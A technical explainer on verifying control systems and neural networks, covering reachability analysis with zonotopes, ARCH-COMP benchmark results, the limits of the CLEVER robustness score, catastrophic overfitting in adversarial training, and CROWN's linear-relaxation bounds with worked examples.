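Sum-of-squares certificates like the Hornet's become impractical beyond about ten variables. For larger systems, an engineer can still get a sound answer from a linear model by treating the linearization error as a disturbance that can take any value within proven limits at any moment. If the linear model is safe under every such disturbance, the real system is safe too, because its actual error is one of them.

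The calculation produces a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time, from any of the specified starting states. Software usually can't compute this set exactly, so it computes a larger one that encloses it. If the larger set never contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. A reachable set doesn't require an equilibrium, as a region of attraction does, so the method suits a car changing lanes.

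### One step of the calculation

Althoff, Stursberg and Buss set out the main version of this method in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* (2008). The earlier example x' = −x + x², which is safe below 1, is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose x starts between 0.2 and 0.4, and we want to know where it can be 0.1 time units later.

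First, linearize at the centre of the set, 0.3. The rate of change there is −0.21 and the slope is −0.4. Writing d for x − 0.3 gives

d' = −0.21 − 0.4d + r

where the remainder r is exactly d². Its limits depend on how far x moves during the step, which isn't known yet. So assume that x stays within 0.13 of the centre, in the box from 0.17 to 0.43. Inside this box, r lies between 0 and 0.0169.

Now ignore the fact that r depends on d, and let it take any value in that range at any moment. The equation is then linear with an unknown input. For a constant r, its solution is

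d(0.1) = 0.9608 d(0) + 0.0980 (−0.21 + r)

Even if r varies, x stays within the bounds found by holding r constant at its two extremes. From the lowest initial value with r = 0, x ends at 0.1833, and from the highest with r = 0.0169, it ends at 0.3772.

The last task is to check that x stays inside the assumed box. Both ends of the set move down throughout the step, so x stays between 0.1833 and 0.4, which is inside the box. This argument isn't circular, because x would have to reach the edge of the box before leaving it, and until then the limits on r hold and keep x between 0.1833 and 0.4.

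| Calculation | Lowest x at t = 0.1 | Highest x at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.1845 | 0.3763 |
| Linear model, no remainder | 0.1833 | 0.3755 |
| Linear model, remainder as a disturbance | 0.1833 | 0.3772 |

The linear model without the remainder misses the true states between 0.3755 and 0.3763. Adding the disturbance makes the computed set sound and only about 1% wider than the exact one. If we had assumed a box of radius 0.11, the check would have failed, because x can end up 0.1167 below the centre.

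With several variables, Althoff and colleagues bound the remainder of each component separately by

½ γᵀHγ

where γ lists the greatest distance from the linearization point in each variable, and H holds the largest absolute value of each second derivative over the box. In the example this is ½ × 0.13 × 2 × 0.13 = 0.0169. The formula limits only the size of the remainder, so r could also be negative, and the bottom of the set would drop to 0.1817. Fang and colleagues keep separate upper and lower limits. They treat the midpoint as a known push and only the rest as a disturbance.

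Althoff and colleagues choose the assumed box by limiting how fast the remainder may widen the set. They use that limit to calculate the largest acceptable remainder, then bound the actual remainder over the resulting box. If that bound is too large, they split the starting set in two and repeat the step for each half.

### Zonotopes

With one variable, the reachable set is an interval. With more, the software needs a shape that it can store compactly and move cheaply, and Althoff and colleagues use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, its generators. It contains every point

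c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ

where each β lies between −1 and 1. The generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square, and a third generator (1, 1) stretches the square along its diagonal into a hexagon. To apply a linear map, the software multiplies the centre and each generator by a matrix. To add a disturbance, it appends the disturbance's generators to the list. Both operations are exact.

Upright boxes would be simpler, but they can grow even when the set of states doesn't. If a system rotates a square by 45 degrees, the upright box around the result is 1.41 times as wide. If each step starts from the previous box, then after eight steps every state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) call this build-up of error the wrapping effect in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable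 Sets*.

Rotating a zonotope introduces no error, but the remainder adds generators at every step. *RAZeR* (2026) explains that software therefore has to keep reducing their number, which enlarges the set. A common method replaces many of the generators with a box, which brings back some of the wrapping.

### Why the bounds widen, and what it costs to tighten them

A wider set has a larger remainder, which makes the next set wider still. In the example, the set has a half-width of 0.1. With very short steps, the slope of −0.4 shrinks it at a rate of 0.04, while the remainder widens it at only 0.005, so the set contracts. But the widening from the remainder grows with the square of the width, and where the slope is positive, both terms widen the set. The computed set can then grow without limit even though the real trajectories stay close together.

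*Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) shows this with a simulated vehicle making a single turn. The program Flow\* computed the vehicle's reachable set over 15 seconds in steps of 0.02 seconds, and the set diverged, apparently because errors from a coarse approximation compounded.

Splitting the set reduces the remainder. If we divide the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 in half and assume a box of radius 0.075 around each centre, the excess width after one step falls from 0.0020 to 0.0007. But the software must then follow two sets. Halving the range of every variable in a 12-variable system would produce 4,096 sets, so Althoff and colleagues split one generator at a time, choosing the one that reduces the remainder most. The two halves of a zonotope usually overlap, and splitting helps less when there are many generators because the overlap is larger.

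Taylor models are another way to reduce the error. A Taylor model writes the current state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that encloses everything the polynomial leaves out. Halving the width of the starting set cuts the error of a first-order model to about a quarter, and that of a third-order model to about a sixteenth. But higher orders need many more coefficients. With 12 variables, a full polynomial has 13 coefficients at order one, 455 at order three and 6,188 at order five, and the software needs one such polynomial for each variable.

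A short calculation can sometimes cover all future time. Althoff and colleagues took 76 seconds to compute the reachable set of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable example, through one full cycle. At the end of the cycle, the set lay inside the starting set, so every later cycle must stay within the states already computed.

### Giving the error to an imagined adversary

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis finds the states from which some controller can keep a system safe against the worst possible disturbance. It treats the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance, and computes a value for each state that shows which side wins. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method works with general nonlinear systems, but that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points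 per variable has a million points for three variables and 10³⁰ for fifteen.

For linear systems, the Hopf formula gives the value at one state at a time, without a grid. In *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024) extend it to nonlinear systems by bounding the linearization error and letting the adversary choose any error within that bound. This adversary is stronger than the real disturbance, so a controller that wins the linear game also wins the real one. At x = 0.3 in the earlier example, the adversary could apply an error of 0.0169, although the true remainder is zero.

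If the controller loses the linear game, the result is inconclusive, because the adversary may have won only by using errors that can't occur. Sharpless and colleagues therefore developed ways to make the analysis less conservative. They applied the method to a pursuit game with five simplified cars, which has 15 variables, too many for standard Hamilton–Jacobi methods.

The zonotope method can also handle many variables, but it takes the controller as fixed instead of searching for the best one. Althoff and colleagues tested it on a chain of water tanks. Increasing the number of tanks from 6 to 30 raised the computing time from 18 seconds to 704, a 39-fold increase. They warn that the method may fail on strongly nonlinear systems, such as chaotic ones.

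### A lane change in a real car

Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), applied the method to a self-driving Cadillac SRX at Carnegie Mellon University. The car was to carry out a plan only after the software had proved it safe. Each plan ended with braking to a safe stop, so that the car wouldn't be in a dangerous position at the end of the period covered by the proof. If the proof failed, the car would continue with the previous plan.

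The car is represented by a bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Its seven variables are the car's position (two variables), heading, speed, rate of turn, sideways slip and front-wheel angle. The model also includes the steering controller, sensor noise and disturbances such as rough road. A fixed safety margin around the planned path would be simpler, but one large enough for a hard swerve, where the car can stray by more than a metre, would stop the car from driving slowly through a narrow gap.

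The test was a 7.5-second double lane change at 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h). The software used steps of 0.01 seconds and zonotopes with up to 1,400 generators. At each step, it enlarged the previous step's remainder bound by a factor of 1.8 and checked that the new remainder stayed inside. If the check failed, the software rejected the plan instead of splitting the set, to keep computing time predictable.

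The proof took 4.2 seconds to compute on a laptop, 1.79 times faster than the maneuver. This was fast enough to check the next plan while the vehicle was driving, but too slow to react to a child stepping into the road. Althoff and Dolan estimated that the software would need an answer within about 0.1 seconds in that case, so they proposed storing proofs for a few emergency maneuvers in advance.

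They drove the maneuver 27 times, about half of them over potholes and loose tarmac. The obstacle and the other traffic were virtual, to avoid a real crash if something failed. In one scenario, the software proved that the car could pass a stationary obstacle before an oncoming vehicle arrived. When the oncoming vehicle started 25 metres closer, the proof failed, and the car's fallback was an already verified plan to stop behind the obstacle.

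### Neural network controllers at ARCH-COMP

When a neural network controls the system, the software also has to bound the network's output at every control step. Treating that output as an independent disturbance usually makes the bounds too loose. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the controller applies u = −x for half a second, so that x becomes x + 0.5u. The true result is half of x, between −0.5 and 0.5. If the software uses only the fact that u lies between −1 and 1, it gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the true range is about ±0.001, but the computed one is about ±58. The better tools therefore keep track of how the network's output depends on the state.

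Researchers compare such tools each year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that runs them on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the same tools except NNV, on the same 12 benchmarks. The four returning tools proved essentially the same properties in both years. CORA uses a curved generalization of zonotopes, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the physical system.

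The table lists the tools that proved the required property for the full starting set. The NNV results are from 2025.

| Benchmark | Proved by |
|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | all five tools |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight, three controllers | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV; immrax for two |
| Simplified car driving to a target | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Single pendulum | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV |
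| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Quadrotor | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | all five tools |
| Cart balancing a pole | none |
| Spacecraft docking | none |

Several tools also showed that the airplane controller and the "more robust" double-pendulum controller violate their requirements. CORA first searches random simulations for a violation, then confirms it with a reachable set, because an ordinary simulation can contain numerical errors.

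The benchmark for an aircraft collision-avoidance system requires safety under every permitted pilot response. The tools checked only one or two fixed rules for choosing the response, so their safe results cover only the responses those rules produce. The system was safe under both rules at the slowest of four initial descent rates and unsafe under both at the two fastest.

On the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in six of the variables, a trillionth of the original volume. In all the runs for which Sasaki and colleagues list its settings, JuliaReach used only first-order terms in the starting state, and it often relied on splitting to compensate.

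The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the obstacle-avoiding robot with a controller trained the standard way, but 2.3 seconds with one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. Both controllers are safe under the benchmark's conditions, so the difference in time reflects how hard their safety is to prove.

The cart and pole is difficult partly because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after reducing the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

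Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying spacecraft docking to its nonlinear safety rule, which sets a speed limit that depends on distance. This seems incomplete because CORA's computed set grew explosively before the rule was applied, even though simulated trajectories looked stable. The spacecraft's equations are linear, so the growth can't come from linearizing its motion. The network and its repeated interaction with the spacecraft are more likely causes. JuliaReach did prove the property when the range of starting speeds was halved.

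These controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The main change in 2026 was speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, mostly because of better software.

### What the proofs still assume

A sound reachable set encloses every solution of the nonlinear equations, but those equations may not describe the machine accurately. The docking benchmark's equations are themselves a linearization of orbital motion, and the benchmark doesn't include a bound on the linearization error. A proof that covered every solution of these equations could still miss the real spacecraft's path.

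Small modeling choices can reverse a result. In the benchmarks, a controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between, but immrax models the controller as responding continuously. On the single pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation where the other tools proved safety. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report a similar disagreement on attitude control, although they write in their section on immrax that it verified that benchmark. The 2026 report contains the same contradiction.

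The disturbance limits also need evidence from outside the proof. For the Cadillac's position and heading sensors, Althoff and Dolan used limits of three standard deviations, which cover 99.7% of readings if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors were independent and the car took a reading at each of the 750 steps, about two readings of each quantity would fall outside the limits. The proof wouldn't apply then, though the car wouldn't necessarily crash. They estimated the limits for rough road and left validating them in extensive test drives for future work.

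Other drivers are another source of uncertainty. The software assumed that they would obey traffic rules, except that they might exceed the speed limit by up to 20%. If a vehicle was seen breaking a rule, the software stopped assuming that vehicle would follow it.

Each proof covers only its starting set and scenario. In the cruise-control benchmark, the two cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, each with a speed known to within 0.2 metres per second. The front car then brakes with a fixed command, and the proof covers the next five seconds. All five tools solved this benchmark, but none of their proofs applies if the front car brakes harder.

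## The CLEVER score: estimating an image classifier's robustness from sampled gradients

Image classifiers are far larger than the neural controllers at ARCH-COMP, and in 2018 nobody could compute a useful sound bound on how the largest ones respond to small changes in an image. The CLEVER score instead estimates their robustness from sampled gradients. It is based on a correct theorem, so it is easy to mistake for a certificate.

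### Adversarial examples and the safe distance

An image classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier outputs a different class. One measure of robustness is the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. A safety guarantee needs a lower limit on this distance, but attacks, the algorithms that search for adversarial examples, give only an upper limit, since a better attack may find a closer example.

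Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive one from the Lipschitz constant. Let g(x) be the gap between the score of the chosen class and that of a rival class. Suppose g can't change by more than L per unit of distance anywhere within a distance R of the image x₀. Then the rival can't overtake the chosen class within a distance of

min(g(x₀)/L, R)

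For example, if the gap is 3 and L is 10, no change smaller than 0.3 can make the classifier choose the rival. The cap at R is necessary because L may not hold beyond that distance. Repeating this for every rival and taking the smallest result gives a radius within which the decision can't change. The theorem also covers ReLU networks, which aren't differentiable everywhere.

### Where the guarantee is lost

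The smallest valid L is the length of the longest gradient anywhere within the distance R. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Searching a grid of points is also infeasible, because a typical input from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, contains 150,528 numbers.

Weng and colleagues therefore choose 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, calculate the length of the gradient at each point, and keep the largest value from each batch. In extreme value theory, if the maximum of many independent random values settles into a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues fit the one with a finite upper end, the reverse Weibull, to the 500 maxima and use its upper end as L.

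For nearly all of the images tested, a statistical test found no significant mismatch between the fitted distribution and the maxima. But if a steep region is so small that none of the 512,000 samples lands in it, it doesn't affect the maxima, so the fit can't recover it.

The paper's own results show that the score is not a lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example. Weng and colleagues attacked each image, and a score is too high if it exceeds the distance to an adversarial example that the attack found. For the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, this happened with 25% of images when the attack targeted the least likely class, and with 15% when it targeted the runner-up. For two other ImageNet classifiers, the rate was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues describe the errors on Inception-v3 as fairly small. The errors were larger for a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard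 set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.599, but the attack reached that class at an average distance of 0.262.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, for instance by making the gradients tiny or pointing them in the wrong direction. The adversarial examples still exist, but attacks that follow the gradient miss them. Goodfellow used a staircase-shaped function to show that masking can also make CLEVER overestimate the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network.

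A classifier with a single input x shows how this works. Its gap is g(x) = 21 − 40x, which has a slope of −40 everywhere. At x = 0.499 the gap is 1.04, so the theorem gives a safe distance of 1.04/40 = 0.026. This is exact, because the decision changes at x = 0.525. If the input is first rounded up to the next hundredth, the classifier receives h(x) = ceil(100x)/100 instead of x.

| Input x | Rounded input h(x) | Gap g(h(x)) | Slope at x |
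|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.505 | 0.51 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.515 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.521 | 0.53 | −0.2 | 0 |

The decision now changes just above 0.52, only 0.021 away. But the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random samples almost never hit. CLEVER's estimate of L is therefore zero, and the score is its maximum, R.

A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow avoids this problem by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. If each ramp takes up a billionth of a step, its slope is 40 billion. The theorem then applies and gives a safe distance of 1/(40 billion), which is correct but too small to be useful. The chance that any of 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is about 0.05%, so the score is almost certainly still R.

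A developer could add a staircase with 255 steps to a classifier without affecting its output on ordinary digital photographs, which store only 256 levels of brightness per colour. Masking can also happen by accident, for example when a neuron's output levels off and the computer rounds its slope to zero. Goodfellow points out that CLEVER gives no warning in such cases, so a user can't tell a robust network from a masked one.

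### The reply from CLEVER's authors

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the person running the test usually knows about an operation like the staircase and can work around it. They still pass each sampled image through the staircase, but leave it out when calculating the gradient. This works if h(x) is close to x. In the example, every sampled slope then has size 40, and the score is 1.0/40 = 0.025. That is much better than R, but still larger than the true distance of 0.021.

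They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two masking operations: reducing each colour from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. With the runner-up as the target class, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG, so these operations no longer made the classifier look more robust. But the tester has to know which operation masks the gradients, and training can also produce masking in the network's own weights, which leaves no separate operation to omit. Weng and colleagues argue that random sampling is likely to escape the regions where gradients are masked, but they don't prove it.

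The reply also introduces a second-order score for smooth networks. If G is the gap at the image, b the length of the gradient there, and a the largest curvature within the distance R, the gap at distance r is at least G − br − ar²/2. It therefore stays positive up to a distance of

(−b + √(b² + 2aG)) / a

again capped at R. This theorem is correct too, but Weng and colleagues estimate a by sampling, in the same way as L. On a CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the original for 82% of images when the runner-up was the target. They treat a higher score as an improvement. That would make sense for a proved bound, but an estimate may already be too high. Both extensions can make the estimate better, but neither turns it into a bound.

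### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training, a common defence, can produce masked gradients. At each training step, the software alters the images to increase the network's loss, a measure of its error, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Finding the most harmful alteration is very hard, so the fastest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), linearizes the loss at the image. It changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction increases the linearized loss. If the loss were linear over that range, no other allowed alteration could increase it more. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower but more reliable, because it takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

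Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. They tracked its accuracy on test images under both attacks. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the allowed range. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, all three measures changed abruptly:

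| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network appeared twice as robust against the attack used in training but had no robustness left against PGD. The loss had become so curved around each image that its linearization no longer showed which changes were harmful.

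Earlier researchers had reduced the problem by starting FGSM from a random point near the image, and thought the variety helped. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start helps mainly by making the total change smaller, which reduces the linearization error. When they removed the randomness and shortened the step from 8/255 to 7/255, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step. They stopped training before a collapse in all three cases. With changes of up to 10/255, the random-start method also collapsed.

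The collapse happened even in a network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had turned into an edge detector that amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a loss term that penalizes poorly aligned gradients. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every size of change they tested, but made training about three times slower.

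*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a planted pattern controls a network's output. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels and proposes a different single-step attack for training. As a control, the researchers trained the same way with the FGSM step, and one of three runs collapsed.

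In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a collapse in more detail by saving the network's weights every 100 batches of training images. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86%, so a multi-step attack with too few steps can also be misleading.

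Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Because the loss hardly changes, training does almost nothing to pull the weights back. To fix this, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 percentage points.

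None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with this remedy collapsed, though Pan acknowledges that four successes are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one run of the underlying training method, PGD accuracy on the held-out images stayed high even though robustness on the test images had disappeared. That run would not have triggered the reset, because the reset depends on an attack that masking can defeat.

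### Training for local linearity

Another approach is to measure the remainder directly and train the network to keep it small. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define γ as the largest remainder of the loss ℓ over all allowed changes δ:

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

Here ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss at the image. It follows that, for every allowed change,

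|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ

The loss can change by at most the amount the linearization predicts, plus γ. With the true γ, this bound could certify a decision. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the loss stays below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, p stays above one half, so the network still picks the correct class.

Finding the true γ requires searching every allowed change, which is as hard as finding the worst adversarial example. Qin and colleagues only estimate γ, using 50 gradient steps when measuring it and far fewer during training, so their method is not sound.

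The estimate is still useful in training. Qin and colleagues measured γ at around 10 in networks trained against one- or two-step attacks and around 0.1 in networks trained against attacks of four or more steps. They then added γ and the linear term to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network scored 56.4% under a weak attack and 52.8% under their strongest one, which matched the best results of 2019. A network given ordinary adversarial training scored 57.9% and 49.8%, so the weak attack overstated its robustness by much more.

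### Certificates from a proved bound on curvature

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) uses the same formula as second-order CLEVER, but with a proved bound on the curvature a. If the gap is 1, the gradient has length 2 and the proved bound is 4, the formula gives a safe distance of 0.37. If sampling had found a curvature of only 1, the formula would have given 0.45, and an adversarial example could lie between those two distances.

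They prove the bound layer by layer. Let L₁ and L₂ be limits on the slopes of two successive functions, and K₁ and K₂ limits on their curvatures. The curvature of the combined function is then at most

K₁L₂ + K₂L₁²

The second function magnifies the curvature of the first by a factor of at most L₂. The first function stretches distances by a factor of up to L₁, which multiplies the effect of the second function's curvature by up to L₁². The limits for each layer come from its weights and the greatest slope and curvature of its activation function. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a bound for the whole network.

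These products can grow quickly with depth. In tests on handwritten digits, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* reports an average certified distance of 0.485 for a two-layer network but only 0.0045 for a four-layer one. Adding a penalty on the curvature bound during training raised the four-layer figure to 1.05 and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only one percentage point. The penalty reduces the network's curvature and makes the bound tighter.

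On CIFAR-10, Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer network that classified 56.2% of test images correctly. They certified 47.2% of the images against any change of up to 36/255 in Euclidean distance. PGD left 48.5% correctly classified, so the share that withstands every such change lies between 47.2% and 48.5%. These bounds are tight, but they cover only small changes. Altering every pixel value by 8/255, as the attacks described above can do, moves an image about twelve times as far.

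Curvature certificates are sound, apart from rounding errors, whereas CLEVER scores and measured values of γ are not. A proved bound on L would also make CLEVER's original theorem usable as a certificate, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* computes such bounds for fully connected networks. Network size is still a problem for the curvature approach. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* tests its method on a drone controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Even for this small network, the software had to split the problem into about 120,000 pieces, compared with 908,000 for an earlier method.

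### How researchers measure robustness now

A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still includes CLEVER among the methods for estimating Lipschitz constants. But the standard test for large classifiers is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as widely accepted. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and a third looks for the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, tested with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and 30 ImageNet models, tested with changes of up to 4/255.

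Measured robustness still depends on the choice of attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists one ImageNet model that classified 48.4% of images correctly under 100-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that screens models for gradient masking before attacking them. The screening includes comparing attacks that use the model's gradients with attacks that don't.

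Accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper limit on true robustness, because a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further. A fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses in an unusual defence. A widely used checklist, summarized in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), therefore calls for attacks designed for the specific defence being tested.

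## CROWN: proving bounds on a neural network with linear relaxations

CROWN was published in 2018, the same year as CLEVER, and shares several authors with it. CROWN proves a lower limit on a classifier's robustness, whereas CLEVER estimates one. Its proofs use linear relaxations, which are pairs of lines that the true function always lies between, so there is no remainder to bound separately.

### Two lines around a ReLU

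A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose we have already proved that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is exactly z, and if u is at most 0, the output is exactly 0. Either way, a single line describes the unit without error. If the range crosses zero, the unit is unstable and needs two lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph of ReLU only bends upward, so between them it never rises above this line. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. When z is positive, αz is at most z, and when z is negative, αz is at most 0, so this line never rises above the graph.

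For the range [−2, 2], the upper line is (z + 2)/2. It is exact at both ends and too high by 1 at zero. Narrowing the range to [−1, 1] halves this gap, and splitting the range at zero removes it, because the unit is linear on each side.

### A network with two units

Take the network

f = 3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and try to prove that f is positive whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

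At the point (−0.5, 0) both units output 0 and have slope 0, so the tangent predicts 3.5 everywhere. Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each quantity. Each sum is at most 2, so each unit outputs at most 2, and f is at least 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5. This bound is sound, but it doesn't prove that f is positive.

The relaxation replaces each unit with its upper line, because f subtracts the units:

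f ≥ 3.5 − (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5 − x₁

The right side is at least 0.5 on the square, which proves that f is positive there. This bound is tighter than the one from interval arithmetic because x₂ cancels. Interval arithmetic allows both units to output 2 at the same time, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1. The true minimum is 1.5, which f reaches wherever x₁ = 1, since the units then add up to (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

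Changing the constant 3.5 shifts all four figures equally:

| Constant | Tangent predicts | Interval arithmetic: at least | Linear relaxation: at least | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The tangent predicts a positive output in all three rows, but the prediction is wrong in the last row. In the middle row, f is positive, but the relaxation is too conservative to prove it.

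### Working backward through the layers

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works back to the input. For a classifier, the output is the chosen class's score minus another class's score, and this difference has to stay positive for every other class.

The output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, CROWN replaces each unstable unit with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. It then writes each z as a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier and collects terms, so that effects which offset each other cancel, as x₂ did. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function w·x + k that never exceeds the true output. If each input can differ from its value in x₀ by up to ε, the lowest value of this function is

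w·x₀ + k − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

To draw the lines, CROWN needs the range of every unstable unit. It finds these ranges in the same way, starting from the first layer and treating each unit in turn as the output. A loose range in an early layer therefore makes later ranges looser. Suppose f from the example feeds into another ReLU. Interval arithmetic puts f between −0.5 and 3.5, so the new unit appears unstable and adds its own error. The relaxation puts f between 0.5 and 3.5, so the new unit is always on and adds no error.

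### Optimizing the slopes

Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, but some give better bounds than others. For a single unit, the line closest to the graph on average has slope 1 if u is larger than |l|, and slope 0 otherwise. Choosing slopes this way may not give the best bounds for the whole network.

The function ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, so its minimum for x between −1 and 1 is 0. Replacing the ReLU with αx gives the lower bound (α − ½)x, whose minimum on that interval is −|α − ½|. A slope α of 0 or 1 gives −0.5, while a slope of ½ gives the exact minimum, 0.

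α-CROWN, a later version, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. If the search stops early, the bound is looser than necessary but still true.

### Branch and bound

If the best bound is still negative, the verifier can split the problem into cases. For example, for the version of f with the constant 2.5, where the relaxation gave −0.5, it can split on the sign of x₁ + x₂.

If x₁ + x₂ is negative or zero, the first unit outputs 0. Relaxing only the second unit then gives f ≥ 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is at least 0.5. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the first unit outputs exactly x₁ + x₂, but relaxing the second unit still gives a lower bound of −0.5. Splitting this case on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the need for relaxation: f is exactly 2.5 − 2x₁ when x₁ − x₂ is positive and 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ otherwise, and both are at least 0.5. The three cases cover the whole square, so the proven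 lower bound on f is 0.5, which is its true minimum.

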